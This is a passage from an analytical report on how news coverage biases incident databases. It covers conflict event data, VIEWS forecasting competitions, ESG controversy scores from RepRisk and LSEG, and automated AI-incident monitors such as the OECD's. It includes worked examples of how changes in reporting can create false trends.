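The selection also depends on where the newspapers are. Baum and Zhukov (2015), in *Filtering revolution*, collected 213,406 articles about Libya from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries, covering the 2011 uprising and the weeks before it. They matched the articles to a list of 1,510 events and adjusted for differences between countries, such as internet access and distance from Libya.

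| Type of event in Libya | Newspapers in democracies that ran a Libya story afterwards | Newspapers in non-democracies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 22% | 10% |
| Government killings of civilians | 25% | 15% |
| Rebel killings of civilians | 22% | 28% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The other two fit Baum and Zhukov's explanation that authoritarian governments do not want their citizens to read about successful protests. Military alliances do not seem to explain the pattern. Good Authority's *News coverage of civil conflict is biased in both democracies and autocracies*, which summarises the study, adds that newspapers in NATO and non-NATO democracies behaved alike after almost every type of violent event.

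The study probably understates the problem. Its list of events came from newswires and broadcasters such as Reuters, Xinhua and Al Jazeera, so it shows how newspapers choose among events that news agencies already know about, but cannot show which events the agencies missed. It also counts any story about Libya, even one that doesn't mention the previous day's protest or killing.

The effect of language is harder to isolate. ACLED's researchers compared their sources with UCDP's and found that nearly 60% of UCDP's were newswires that compile reports in English. Among ACLED events with only one source, 58% came from reports in other languages. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all of UCDP's sources and the second covers only ACLED's single-source events, which are the most likely to come from a small local outlet. Some English newswire reports are also translations.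 UCDP uses BBC Monitoring, which selectively translates local media.

About 69% of ACLED's events in Somalia come from a single local source, as do 52% in Guatemala and 36% in Burundi. A database that relied on international newswires would probably miss many of these events, but an event with only one source is hard to verify.

### When the trend points the wrong way

A monitor that misses most events can still show trends, but only if the share it misses stays stable. But factors that change the level of violence often also change how much of it is reported.

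In Afghanistan, mobile phone coverage made it more likely that an attack would reach the news. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, a study of that country, explains that phones can also reduce attacks by letting civilians inform on insurgents more safely, or increase them by helping insurgents coordinate and set off bombs remotely. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann found that better phone coverage reduced insurgent violence in Iraq, so the first effect seems to have been stronger there.

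Suppose a district gets its first phone masts and both effects occur. Attacks fall by a quarter, but the share of small attacks that reach the news rises from 25% to 75%. Large attacks always reach the news.

| | Attacks before | Recorded before | Attacks after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Small | 80 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 75 | 60 |

Real violence has fallen by 25%, but recorded violence has risen by 50%. Comparing the district with a neighbour that has no masts would make things worse, because the neighbour's unchanged figures would seem to confirm that phones cause violence. In general, if $N$ is the number of attacks and $r$ the share that the monitor records,

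$$\frac{\text{recorded after}}{\text{recorded before}} = \frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}}$$

If violence falls by a quarter while the share of it that gets recorded doubles, recorded violence rises by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). With the same fall in violence, recorded violence rises whenever the recorded share grows by more than a third. Recorded AI harms could rise in the same way if a chatbot became safer while more journalists began to look for its failures.

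Something similar happened in Weidmann's Afghan data, although there the real effect was close to zero. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when only attacks reported in the news were counted, but the effect disappeared in the military data. The abstract of the published article, Weidmann (2016), is a little more cautious, attributing the apparent effect "partly" to better reporting.

Weidmann proposed a test for this problem, based on the same idea as the table's row for large attacks. If better reporting explains an apparent increase in violence, the increase should shrink as the analysis moves from small attacks to large ones. It did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to a study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, who had found that phone coverage made violence in Africa more likely. In their reply, *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), they reran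 the test in several ways and found no sign of reporting bias in some versions, so the African finding is still disputed.

The test can mislead because it assumes that nearly all large attacks make the news, which is doubtful in a place like Balochistan. It would also fail if insurgents switched from large bombings to small shootings, because the number of large attacks would then fall even if total violence did not.

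### What local sources and translation change

Local reporters can find a lot of violence that conflict monitors miss. Shaver and colleagues paid seven freelance journalists in five countries to report every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, newsworthy or not, and compared the reports with ACLED's data. Some matches were uncertain, so the study gives a range for the number of events missing from ACLED.

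| Country | Events reported by the journalists | New to ACLED | ACLED's own count for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 184 | 113–140 | 587 |
| Peru | 34 | 19–21 | 169 |
| Zimbabwe | 31 | 18–20 | 24 |
| South Africa | 19 | 7–10 | 194 |
| Mozambique | 18 | 4–9 | 30 |

In one month, the two journalists in Pakistan reported 59 to 83 deaths that were missing from ACLED, equal to at least a third of the deaths it had recorded. Much of the fighting ACLED missed was in Balochistan. But the journalists also missed at least 516 of ACLED's 587 events, so even the combined list is probably far from complete.

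Photos and videos added much less, between about 1% and 4% of all recorded unrest, depending on the country. They were most useful for small peaceful protests. One interviewee said agencies film protests of as few as fifteen people, while a written story usually needs thousands.

Local sources have their own biases. Advocacy groups and governments have reasons to exaggerate some attacks and play down others. Local newspapers may leave out violence against women or ethnic minorities, and threats can silence local reporters more easily than foreign ones. *Crowdseeding in Eastern Congo* (2016) describes a method that doesn't rely on the media, in which villagers in randomly selected communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo reported events by text message. Random selection makes the villages a more representative sample than the places journalists visit, but the method still depends on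 someone in each village being able and willing to send the message.

The evidence on machine translation is much thinner. In Hong and colleagues' check of GDELT, records from other languages were almost as accurate as those from English. This suggests that translation adds few errors on average across languages, but it does not show how many events translation adds. Shaver and colleagues recommend automated translation of local media but did not test it, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it to check records that GDELT already had. Neither study compared a database's coverage with and without translated sources. GDELT's figure of 98.4% does not show the effect on coverage either, because it covers only material that GDELT has already collected. Even with translation, a database would still miss attacks that no outlet reported.

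Adding sources can also create the false trend described above. If ACLED gained a local partner in a country in 2022, its count there could jump that year even if violence had not changed. ACLED's researchers accept this risk because using only the sources from 1997 would mean ignoring much better information. To tell a real increase in violence from the effect of a wider search, an analyst could separately count the events that the older sources would have caught on their own.

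## How well event data forecast conflict

Forecasting systems learn from the same event records, so they predict recorded violence, and their forecasts have the same gaps as the records. VIEWS (Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), a system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), produces monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University. PRIO's project report *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users, but PRIO rarely learns what they do with the forecasts.

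VIEWS forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. It first adds up the deaths that UCDP has recorded in each country and month. For Africa and the Middle East, it also does this for grid cells about 55 km across. It then combines these totals with other data about each place, such as literacy, infant mortality and events from ACLED. In training, the program pairs the data for one month with the number of deaths, say, six months later, and looks for patterns. It then applies those patterns to June's data to forecast deaths in December.

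The forecasts can look a lot like the past. In *The geometry of conflict* (2026), VIEWS's forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 resembles a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid cells, but only 7 cells had that many. A rival model predicted 8 such cells. The paper promotes that model, so this example may not be typical.

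### Scoring a forecast made of probabilities

A forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two deaths are likely, or that there is a 1% chance of 120. An aid agency would want to know which, so VIEWS's latest competition asked for probabilities. Its main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible death toll $x$, CRPS takes the forecast probability $F(x)$ that the toll will be $x$ or lower. It compares this with the outcome, which counts as 0 below the actual toll $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards, then squares the gaps and adds them up:

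$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the number of deaths it was off by.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, give an example with two forecasts.

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
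| B: 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

If nobody dies, forecast A's probability is 0.1 too low at every toll from 0 to 100, so its score is 101 × 0.1² = 1.01. Averaged over one outcome of each kind, B does better, with a score of 30 against A's 41.41.

But about 99% of grid-cell months have no deaths. If 101 people died in each of the other 1%, A would average 1.8 and B would still average 30. A forecast that was certain of peace everywhere would beat both, with an average of 1.01. A forecast that gave every cell the correct 1% chance of 101 deaths would average 1.00. Forecasters who know the overall risk but can't tell which cells are in danger therefore score almost no better than someone who always predicts peace.

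### What the competitions found

*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the first VIEWS competition, in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa. They submitted their forecasts by the end of September 2020 for the six months from October. The target was the change in the logarithm of deaths, so a rise from 100 to 270 counted about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700.

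On common measures, most entries in the competition did worse than a model that always predicted no change. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) is more positive, reporting that models could predict changes better than a baseline and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Both accounts can be true, because a few entries did beat the no-change model. But beating the average entry is a weak test if most entries do worse than the no-change model.

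The 2023/24 challenge drew 24 contributions from 13 teams. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. As a test, they also forecast deaths for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year. The challenge closed in 2025, and PRIO publishes the results on an online leaderboard. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models came first in the VIEWS team's ranking of grid-cell entries for July 2024 to June 2025.

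Their scores for the six test years show that a winning margin can be small. The simple benchmarks in the table either predict no deaths anywhere or reuse past death counts from the cell alone or from the cell and its neighbours.

| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues' main model (CRPS) | Best simple benchmark that year (CRPS) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 5.4% |
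| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 3.9% |

Averaged over the six years, the model scored only 2.9% better than predicting zero deaths everywhere.

CRPS may be too harsh here. The scores for 2021 and 2022 are several times worse than those for the other years, probably because of mass killing in Ethiopia that neither the model nor the benchmarks came close to predicting. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the number of deaths was 0.99998, so the score mostly reflects how violent the period was. Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that small differences in score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. A second measure, based only on the probability given to the correct range of deaths, supports that conclusion. On that measure, where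 a perfect score is 0.014, the model averaged 0.077, while the best benchmarks averaged 0.09 in Hegre and colleagues' calculation.

For whole countries, the strongest benchmark treats the death counts of the past 12 months as equally likely outcomes. Its average error was 49.4, compared with 56.8 for predicting no deaths. A benchmark that assumed the latest month's violence would continue did much worse, averaging 158, mostly because its error in 2023 was 679. The grid-cell scores imply that nearly all of that year's error came from one cell, where the benchmark predicted about 122,000 deaths every month. The cell was probably in Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray ended in November 2022, just after the data for that forecast stopped.

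A forecast of "no change" is not always hard to beat. The first competition used a logarithm, which limited how much a war that suddenly ended could hurt that forecast's score. When the score counts deaths directly, one such war can badly worsen the forecast's result for the whole year.

### Continuing wars and new ones

Suppose that 30 of 200 countries are at war. A year later, 27 of those wars continue and 3 new ones have started elsewhere. A forecast of no change is right about 194 countries, an accuracy of 97%. It finds 90% of the wars with a precision of 90%, but misses all 3 new ones.

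Real systems also get most of their performance from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists average precision scores for an early version of VIEWS. On this measure, a random guess scores about the base rate and a perfect ranking scores 1. A bare baseline scored 0.049, adding data on past conflict raised this to 0.225, and the full system reached 0.277, so conflict history accounts for about three quarters of the gain. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a newer model that uses only past conflict beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on the same measure for all three types of violence tested.

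Most deaths also occur in wars that are already well known, where no forecasting system is needed to identify the risk. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts the most conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025 in Ukraine (57,166), followed by Israel and Palestine (17,427) and the Democratic Republic of Congo (14,537).

New outbreaks are harder to forecast, partly because there are so few to learn from. Fewer than 0.4% of grid-cell months from 1990 to 2017 had any recorded deaths, and only some of those were new outbreaks. Poverty or weak government raises the risk, but many poor countries stay peaceful for decades, and such conditions change too slowly to show when fighting will start. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their 2018 forecasts put the chance of any deaths in a given month below 1% for a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where many people then died.

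Some methods can't predict an outbreak of conflict. In the preprint of the challenge article, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) write that one entry, based on each country's own death counts, can't do so because of how it is built. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, study a related problem in models that estimate how often a country moves between states such as peace and war. If a country has had 400 months of peace and no war, the simplest estimate of its monthly risk of war is 0 out of 400, so the model predicts permanent peace with complete certainty.

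That certainty is unjustified. If the true risk of war were 0.75% a month, or about 9% a year, a country would still have a 5% chance of going 400 months without one. Decades of peace therefore can't rule out a risk that most governments would want to know about. Forecasters can use data from similar countries, but they have to judge which countries are similar enough.

### Can language models predict escalation?

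Nemkova tested whether language models could predict a rise in violence in 22 countries, defined as deaths over 30 days exceeding 130% of a recent two-week baseline. Violence rose by this definition in 132 of the 660 held-out cases. The two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, received only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on 968 earlier cases. It received eleven features describing the previous 30 days, such as total deaths and whether violence was increasing, but not the country's name.

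The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The coverage groups are based on the attention ratio, the number of articles per recorded event. A ratio of up to 2 is low, and a ratio of more than 10 is high.

| Forecaster | All 660 cases | Low coverage (210) | Medium coverage (330) | High coverage (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
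| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama, country and dates | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 low-coverage cases, so it did exactly as well as always answering "yes". GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 high-coverage cases and missed the five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and suspects this is due to uneven news coverage in their training data.

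The first conclusion fits the results but is unsurprising, because a model given only "Somalia" and a date can draw only on Somalia's reputation, while the logistic regression was given data on the latest deaths and the baseline itself. The results give less support to the link with coverage, since Llama also answered "yes" in all 30 cases from Ukraine and all 30 from Israel, the most heavily covered country in the study. Its answers seem to have followed a country's reputation for war, whether or not the war was well covered.

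In a second test, Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months, and both models' overall scores fell. In low-coverage countries, Llama stopped answering "yes" every time, so its recall fell from 100% to 40%, but its precision rose from 25% to 30%. GPT-4o's recall and precision both fell. Neither model had the recent death counts, so both had to judge whether deaths would rise 30% above an unknown number. Nemkova acknowledges that better evidence might have helped.

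Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models much richer evidence, including conflict statistics and other programs' forecasts. On 310 cases from five countries, Llama scored 0.278. Its score rose to 0.379 when it had to name the kind of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then follow an instruction for that kind. Escalation occurred in 21% of cases, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 0.35, which is within the margin of error of the better result. Neither study tested a current model with good evidence and time to search the news.

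### Judging an early-warning claim

Anyone who claims to predict harm should show that the system beats a forecast of no change. The choice of measure matters as much as the benchmark, because a useless system can look good if evaluators report only one measure or leave out one of the two trivial forecasts, always "no" and always "yes". In Nemkova's test, always answering "no" would have been right in 80% of cases, against about 65% for the logistic regression, but its F1 score would have been zero. Always answering "yes" would have had a respectable F1 score despite being right in only 20% of cases.

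Evaluations need to score new outbreaks separately, because continuing wars dominate any average, and to report how many outbreaks they included. The logistic regression caught all five escalations in the high-coverage countries, but a system that catches 55% of escalations on average would catch all five about one time in twenty. Testing a system on outbreaks may therefore take many years or many countries.

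Evaluations should also report results separately for places with high and low news coverage. If a system correctly predicts an attack in a district that no reporter can reach, the attack never enters the database and the warning counts as a false alarm. A system trained on such data learns to predict peace in that district, and because the test data have the same gap, the prediction is scored as correct.

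Emerging AI harms are more like new outbreaks of conflict than continuing wars, and there is much less past data on them. Suppose a chatbot feature has been available for a year and nobody has recorded a case of a particular harm. By the same calculation as for the 400 months of peace, the chance of at least one case in a given month could still be as high as 22%, even if the monitor would have caught every case. A forecaster could use data from older chatbots, much as VIEWS uses data from other countries, but a new model may fail in ways that older ones did not.

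## How ESG screening finds and scores company incidents

Investors have their own version of the conflict databases. ESG screening companies search the news for corporate misconduct and sell the results as event records and scores. They call a recorded case an ESG controversy or a risk incident. In a review of the research, Bel-Oms defines a controversy as bad behaviour that reaches the media and catches investors' attention, so a chemical leak that no news outlet reports doesn't count.

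The buyers are mostly banks, investors and large companies, which use the data to check borrowers, investments and suppliers. Wharton Research Data Services also offers one such database to universities (*RepRisk ESG Data Science and Quantitative Solutions*). A flag has no automatic consequence, but a fund might sell its shares or question the company's management, and a bank might ask for more information before lending. Public rankings also use the flags. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Human rights risks and the need for an outside-in perspective* describes how a human rights benchmark uses them to assess serious allegations against companies.

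### One report through RepRisk

RepRisk, a Swiss company, combines machine search with human analysts. It collects more than 2.5 million documents a day from over 150,000 public sources in 30 languages, including news sites, regulators, blogs and social media. These could include, for example, a local Czech newspaper's report that a leak at a chemical plant has injured twelve workers. RepRisk excludes what companies publish about themselves because of the risk of greenwashing.

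Software removes duplicates and groups related reports, which leaves about 150,000 documents a day. Machine-learning models then predict whether each document is relevant, which companies it names and which of 28 issues it concerns. According to RepRisk's *Unparalleled accuracy*, the software discards irrelevant results and queues the rest, and two analysts review each one. The team has just over 150 analysts, so each would have to read about 1,000 documents a day to cover everything. Analysts can reject false alarms but never see reports the software wrongly discards, so their review improves precision much more than recall.

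If the leak gets through, the analysts rate its severity as low, medium or high. The rating depends on the consequences, the number of people affected and whether the cause was an accident, negligence, intent or a systematic practice. They also record whether the company has faced this issue in this location before. The newspaper already has a rating for reach, which is limited for local media, medium for most national media and high for a few global outlets. A senior analyst approves the record. RepRisk doesn't verify allegations, so it doesn't check whether the leak happened as described.

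The incident then raises the company's score on the RepRisk Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The increase depends on severity, reach and novelty, and is larger for companies with little past exposure. Suppose the leak raises the score of the plant's owner to 40. The score stays there for two weeks, falls by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25, and then takes 18 months to reach zero. Without new incidents, the score returns to zero after about 20 months, whether or not anyone has repaired the plant. The current score is therefore better described as a measure of media and stakeholder attention, as RepRisk does, than as a measure of conduct.

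Because incidents are rated for reach, uneven news coverage affects scores twice. Incidents at a company that global outlets follow closely are more likely to be found, and each one found raises the company's score by more.

RepRisk handles duplicates much better than GDELT. It records an incident once, from the most influential source, and adds it again only if the story develops, a more influential source picks it up, or the same issue comes up for the same company and country after six weeks. Under the six-week rule, a single unresolved dispute could produce as many as nine entries in a year. Repeat entries are useful to a lender who wants to know that the problem continues, but they make the total a poor count of separate events.

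### LSEG's automated score

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) leaves much less to judgement. Its staff collect the controversies, with software suggesting relevant passages, but the scoring is automatic and nobody can adjust the result. LSEG (2026) counts controversies under 23 topics, such as child labour, price-fixing and customer health and safety. The published formula has no severity rating like RepRisk's, so a fatal accident and a misleading advertisement each count as one.

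LSEG multiplies each company's count by a weight that depends on its market value:

| Market value | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 0.33 |
| 2 billion to 10 billion | 0.67 |
| Under 2 billion | 1 |

The methodology calls these "severity weights", although they depend only on size. A company with no recorded controversies scores 100. LSEG ranks the others within their industry:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{companies with a worse value} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{companies with the same value}}{\text{all companies with controversies}}$$

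The company being scored counts as one of those with the same value. In LSEG's worked example, two of 22 water companies have one controversy each. The mid-sized company has a weighted value of 0.67 and scores 75, because only the small one is worse. The small one has a weighted value of 1 and scores 25. The other 20 companies score 100.

LSEG then averages the controversy score with the company's general ESG score, but only if the controversy score is lower. This reduces the small water company's score from 63.9 to 44.5, while the mid-sized company's score stays at 41.5 despite its controversy.

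Ranking has other odd effects. If only one company in an industry has any controversies, it scores 50 whether it has one or twenty. A large company with three controversies has a value of 0.99, so it ranks slightly better than a small company with one.

### Why weights can't restore missing incidents

LSEG gives large companies a lower weight because they attract more media attention. That is a sensible reason for a correction, but LSEG uses simple multiples of one third rather than estimating how much more attention large companies get.

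Suppose an industry has 100 large and 100 small companies, and each has one incident of the same severity. The press reports all 100 incidents at the large companies but only 33 at the small ones.

| | Large companies | Small companies in the news | Small companies not in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Weighted value of each | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Controversy score | 62 | 12 | 100 |

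The weights give both size groups the same weighted total, 33. But 67 of the small companies have no recorded incidents, and the other 33 bear the penalty for all 100. Small companies still have an average score of 71, against 62 for large ones, although all 200 behaved equally badly. The weights can change only the value of incidents that someone has recorded. An investor choosing between two small companies could easily pick the worse one because its local newspaper had closed.

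Researchers have found a bias towards larger companies in another part of the same provider's data, the ESG scores from Refinitiv, which LSEG now publishes under its own name. Refinitiv claimed to have minimised this bias, but Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) found in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* that it remained. *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, reports that the bias had grown. Each one-unit increase in company size went with 5.8 more points on the ESG score, up from 3.5 in 2019.

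This result concerns the general ESG score and its environmental, social and governance parts, so it does not show whether the controversy weights work. The general score and its parts rest mostly on what companies disclose, which favors large companies because they disclose more. Bias from news coverage works against large companies, because they appear in the news more often.

### Where the company is based

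A company's home country also affects its chance of appearing in the data. Mirova's *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors* summarises a 2023 paper on this by Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud. Companies headquartered in English-speaking countries were five times as likely as the average company to be covered as part of a controversy, and those in French-speaking countries were three times as likely. The paper attributes the bias to rating agencies' reliance on a concentrated set of media sources. It describes controversy data for large French, British and American companies as reliable only to some extent.

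RepRisk's *Advancing academic and corporate research to inspire innovation* lists the paper among research that used RepRisk's data. If the ratios come from those data, searching in many languages did not remove the bias.

Some of the difference could be real. The United States has many very large companies and a lot of lawsuits, so its companies might have more controversies even if every country's press were equally thorough. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a record of misconduct that doesn't depend on the news, such as the results of comparable safety inspections.

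*Theory and Empirical Evidence on the Accuracy of ESG Metrics* (Funken, 2022) used Refinitiv's data for 2002 to 2021 to compare each region's share of the companies with controversies with its share of all rated companies. Asian companies were consistently under-represented among those with controversies. American companies were strongly represented at first, but from 2015 European companies tended to be more prominent. The bias can therefore change in size and direction, so a single correction factor for each country would soon be out of date.

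RepRisk's own figures are less informative. About 33% of the companies in its database are headquartered in Asia, the largest share of any region, but we can't tell whether Asia is over- or underrepresented without knowing how many companies operate there.

### When coverage grows

RepRisk's current methodology lists 30 search languages, up from 23 in an earlier version, although Vietnamese is still marked as "coming soon". The additions include Bulgarian, Croatian and Czech, so RepRisk would once have missed the Czech leak unless someone had also reported it in another language.

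Other measures of coverage have grown too. An older RepRisk brochure lists 100,000 sources and 500,000 documents, compared with 150,000 sources and 2.5 million documents now. According to an older description from the UC3M library in Madrid, RepRisk added 30 to 50 companies a day, and it now adds about 100.

RepRisk nevertheless advertises a consistent time series since January 2007, and defends that claim by saying its rules have stayed the same. Its brochure describes the methodology as "unchanged since 2007", and an executive made a similar point to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. The rules for rating an incident may well be unchanged, but applying them to more newspapers will still produce more incidents.

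Suppose an Italian manufacturer has six incidents every year, two of which reach the English-language press. If the provider starts reading Italian newspapers and finds five of the six, the company's recorded incidents rise by 150% with no change in its conduct. Its score could rise even more sharply, because RepRisk's index gives extra weight to new issues and to companies with little past exposure. Both will often apply to companies that become visible through a new language. The limited reach of local newspapers would offset part of this effect.

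Refinitiv's data show how much the choice of denominator matters. The counts below come from Funken, and the last column gives their ratio.

| Year | Controversies | Companies rated | Controversies per rated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 418 | 832 | 0.50 |
| 2014 | 2,293 | 4,361 | 0.53 |
| 2015 | 1,019 | 5,268 | 0.19 |
| 2016 | 2,201 | 6,150 | 0.36 |
| 2019 | 3,020 | 8,933 | 0.34 |

Between 2002 and 2019, the number of controversies rose more than sevenfold, but the number per rated company fell by about a third. The total rose mostly because the database grew, and the number per rated company could have fallen because the companies added later were smaller and got less press, so neither figure shows how conduct changed. Funken also suggests that better detection explains part of the increase in controversies per affected company.

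The 2015 dip is even harder to believe. Recorded controversies fell by more than half the year the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, then doubled the next year. Refinitiv gives no explanation. Funken suspects the dip came from a change to the data when the provider, then part of Thomson Reuters, introduced new scores.

Providers can also revise past scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) found widespread changes to Refinitiv's historical ratings, and tests of the link between ESG scores and share returns gave different results with the original and the rewritten data. LSEG now freezes scores once they are more than five fiscal years old, even if it later finds errors in the underlying data. This makes old results reproducible but leaves known errors uncorrected.

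To measure a real trend, an analyst would need to hold the companies, languages and sources fixed, as with ACLED's local partners. That requires knowing when the provider added each source, and a customer would have to request those dates.

### How far the lists agree

ESG providers disagree a lot. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six agencies and attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same attribute in different ways. The rest came from differences in which attributes they include and how they weight them. These were overall ratings, which also cover things like company policies, so the 56% figure does not show how much two agencies' lists of incidents overlap.

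Funken compared Refinitiv's data on strikes with official records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 2017, Refinitiv listed 27 US companies with strikes and the bureau listed seven organisations, but only AT&T was on both lists.

Much of the mismatch comes from different definitions. The bureau counts only stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, and it includes public bodies such as the City of Oakland, which Refinitiv doesn't rate. But this doesn't explain why Charter Communications, a large listed cable company, appears only in the bureau's list. Refinitiv seems to have missed that strike.

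The two sources' totals for 2002 to 2021 are much closer, with 300 cases in Refinitiv of a US company having a strike in a given year and 311 stoppages in the bureau's data. Funken treats the similar totals as a sign that the data are reasonable. The 2017 lists show why this is weak evidence, since two sources can have similar totals while recording mostly different events. Anyone validating an incident monitor should therefore match individual cases.

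Two providers that knew about the same events could publish different counts. Refinitiv recorded 60 competition controversies for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2020. Several concerned Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, with separate entries for different countries and critics. Funken considers this defensible because the actors and legal steps differed, but another provider could reasonably record the purchase as one controversy.

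Searching by category can also miss incidents. Refinitiv listed 23 "business ethics" controversies for Volkswagen in 2017, and 20 of them were about the emissions scandal. Someone searching only the "environmental" category would have missed those 20.

### Early warnings and missed ones

Screening has sometimes flagged a company well before a disaster. In August 2016, the rating provider MSCI cut the credit bureau Equifax to its lowest ESG rating over concerns about data security. In September 2017, Equifax disclosed a breach that had exposed the personal data of more than 140 million people. The value of this case as evidence depends on how many other companies had the same rating and no breach.

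Volkswagen is the best-known failure of ESG ratings. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named it the leader of its industry. Days later, US regulators accused it of using software to cheat on emissions tests. The indices use broad ESG ratings, but a news search would also have missed the cheating, because it can't find misconduct that nobody has made public.

In larger tests, Funken found no persistent link between Refinitiv's standard ESG scores and later controversies, or between the scores and company-specific share-price volatility. The scores indicated controversies better after he adjusted for company size and gave more weight to categories that had been informative in the past. These tests used scores based on company disclosures, so they provide little evidence about whether past incidents predict new ones.

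The evidence is mixed on whether controversies lead to financial losses. REYL, a private bank, found no real difference in returns between companies with high and low controversy risk. A study summarised by Mirova linked controversies to lower profit margins and operating returns. Both findings could be right if share prices already reflect the damage by the time an investor sees the score.

Share prices can react quickly to allegations about a company. When allegations about working conditions at the call-centre company Teleperformance spread in November 2022, its shares fell by 33.9% in one day, according to DPAM's *Costly controversies*. Over ten days, the fall was only 8.5%. To help an investor, a screening system would have had to flag the problem before 10 November. The price fall shows that investors cared about the allegations, but it doesn't show that incident data could have predicted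 them.

Share prices are also a poor measure of harm, since the call-centre workers' conditions were presumably just as bad the day before. Predictions of harm to people are harder to test because past incidents can affect later reporting. After one scandal, journalists watch a company more closely and find more of its later failures. Its past incidents will then seem to predict new ones, even if it behaves no worse than its competitors. A fair test would use outcomes that don't depend on the press, such as workplace injury records. News-based monitors of AI harm have the same problem with any company whose chatbot has already made headlines.

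## Monitors that find AI incidents in the news

News-based monitors of AI harm borrow from both conflict databases and ESG screening. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the largest of the three described here, is fully automated and held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, people submit articles and editors turn them into entries. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's cases and adds none of its own.

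### From article to entry

The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD looks only at events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a welfare office's software has wrongly stopped payments to forty families. If Event Registry doesn't include this newspaper, the case never enters the process. Even if it does, a report that blames a "computer error" would probably not get an AI-related tag.

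About 1,000 events a day pass this filter. Two OpenAI language models from 2024 then assess the events using Event Registry's summaries. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. No later step recovers an event that either model wrongly discards, so the monitor could miss the case if the summary mentions the new software but not the families.

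The models then read and label the full articles, and the event gets the most common label. If one article describes an incident and two describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. This vote helps when a single reporter has misunderstood the story, but articles about the same event are rarely independent. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, it is counted ten times and can outweigh an article by the one reporter who found an injured victim. The rules also conflict when one article is labelled "hazard" and nine are labelled "unrelated". The majority vote would drop the event, but the OECD also says that it drops an event if none of the articles describes an incident or hazard, which implies that one such article is enough to keep it.

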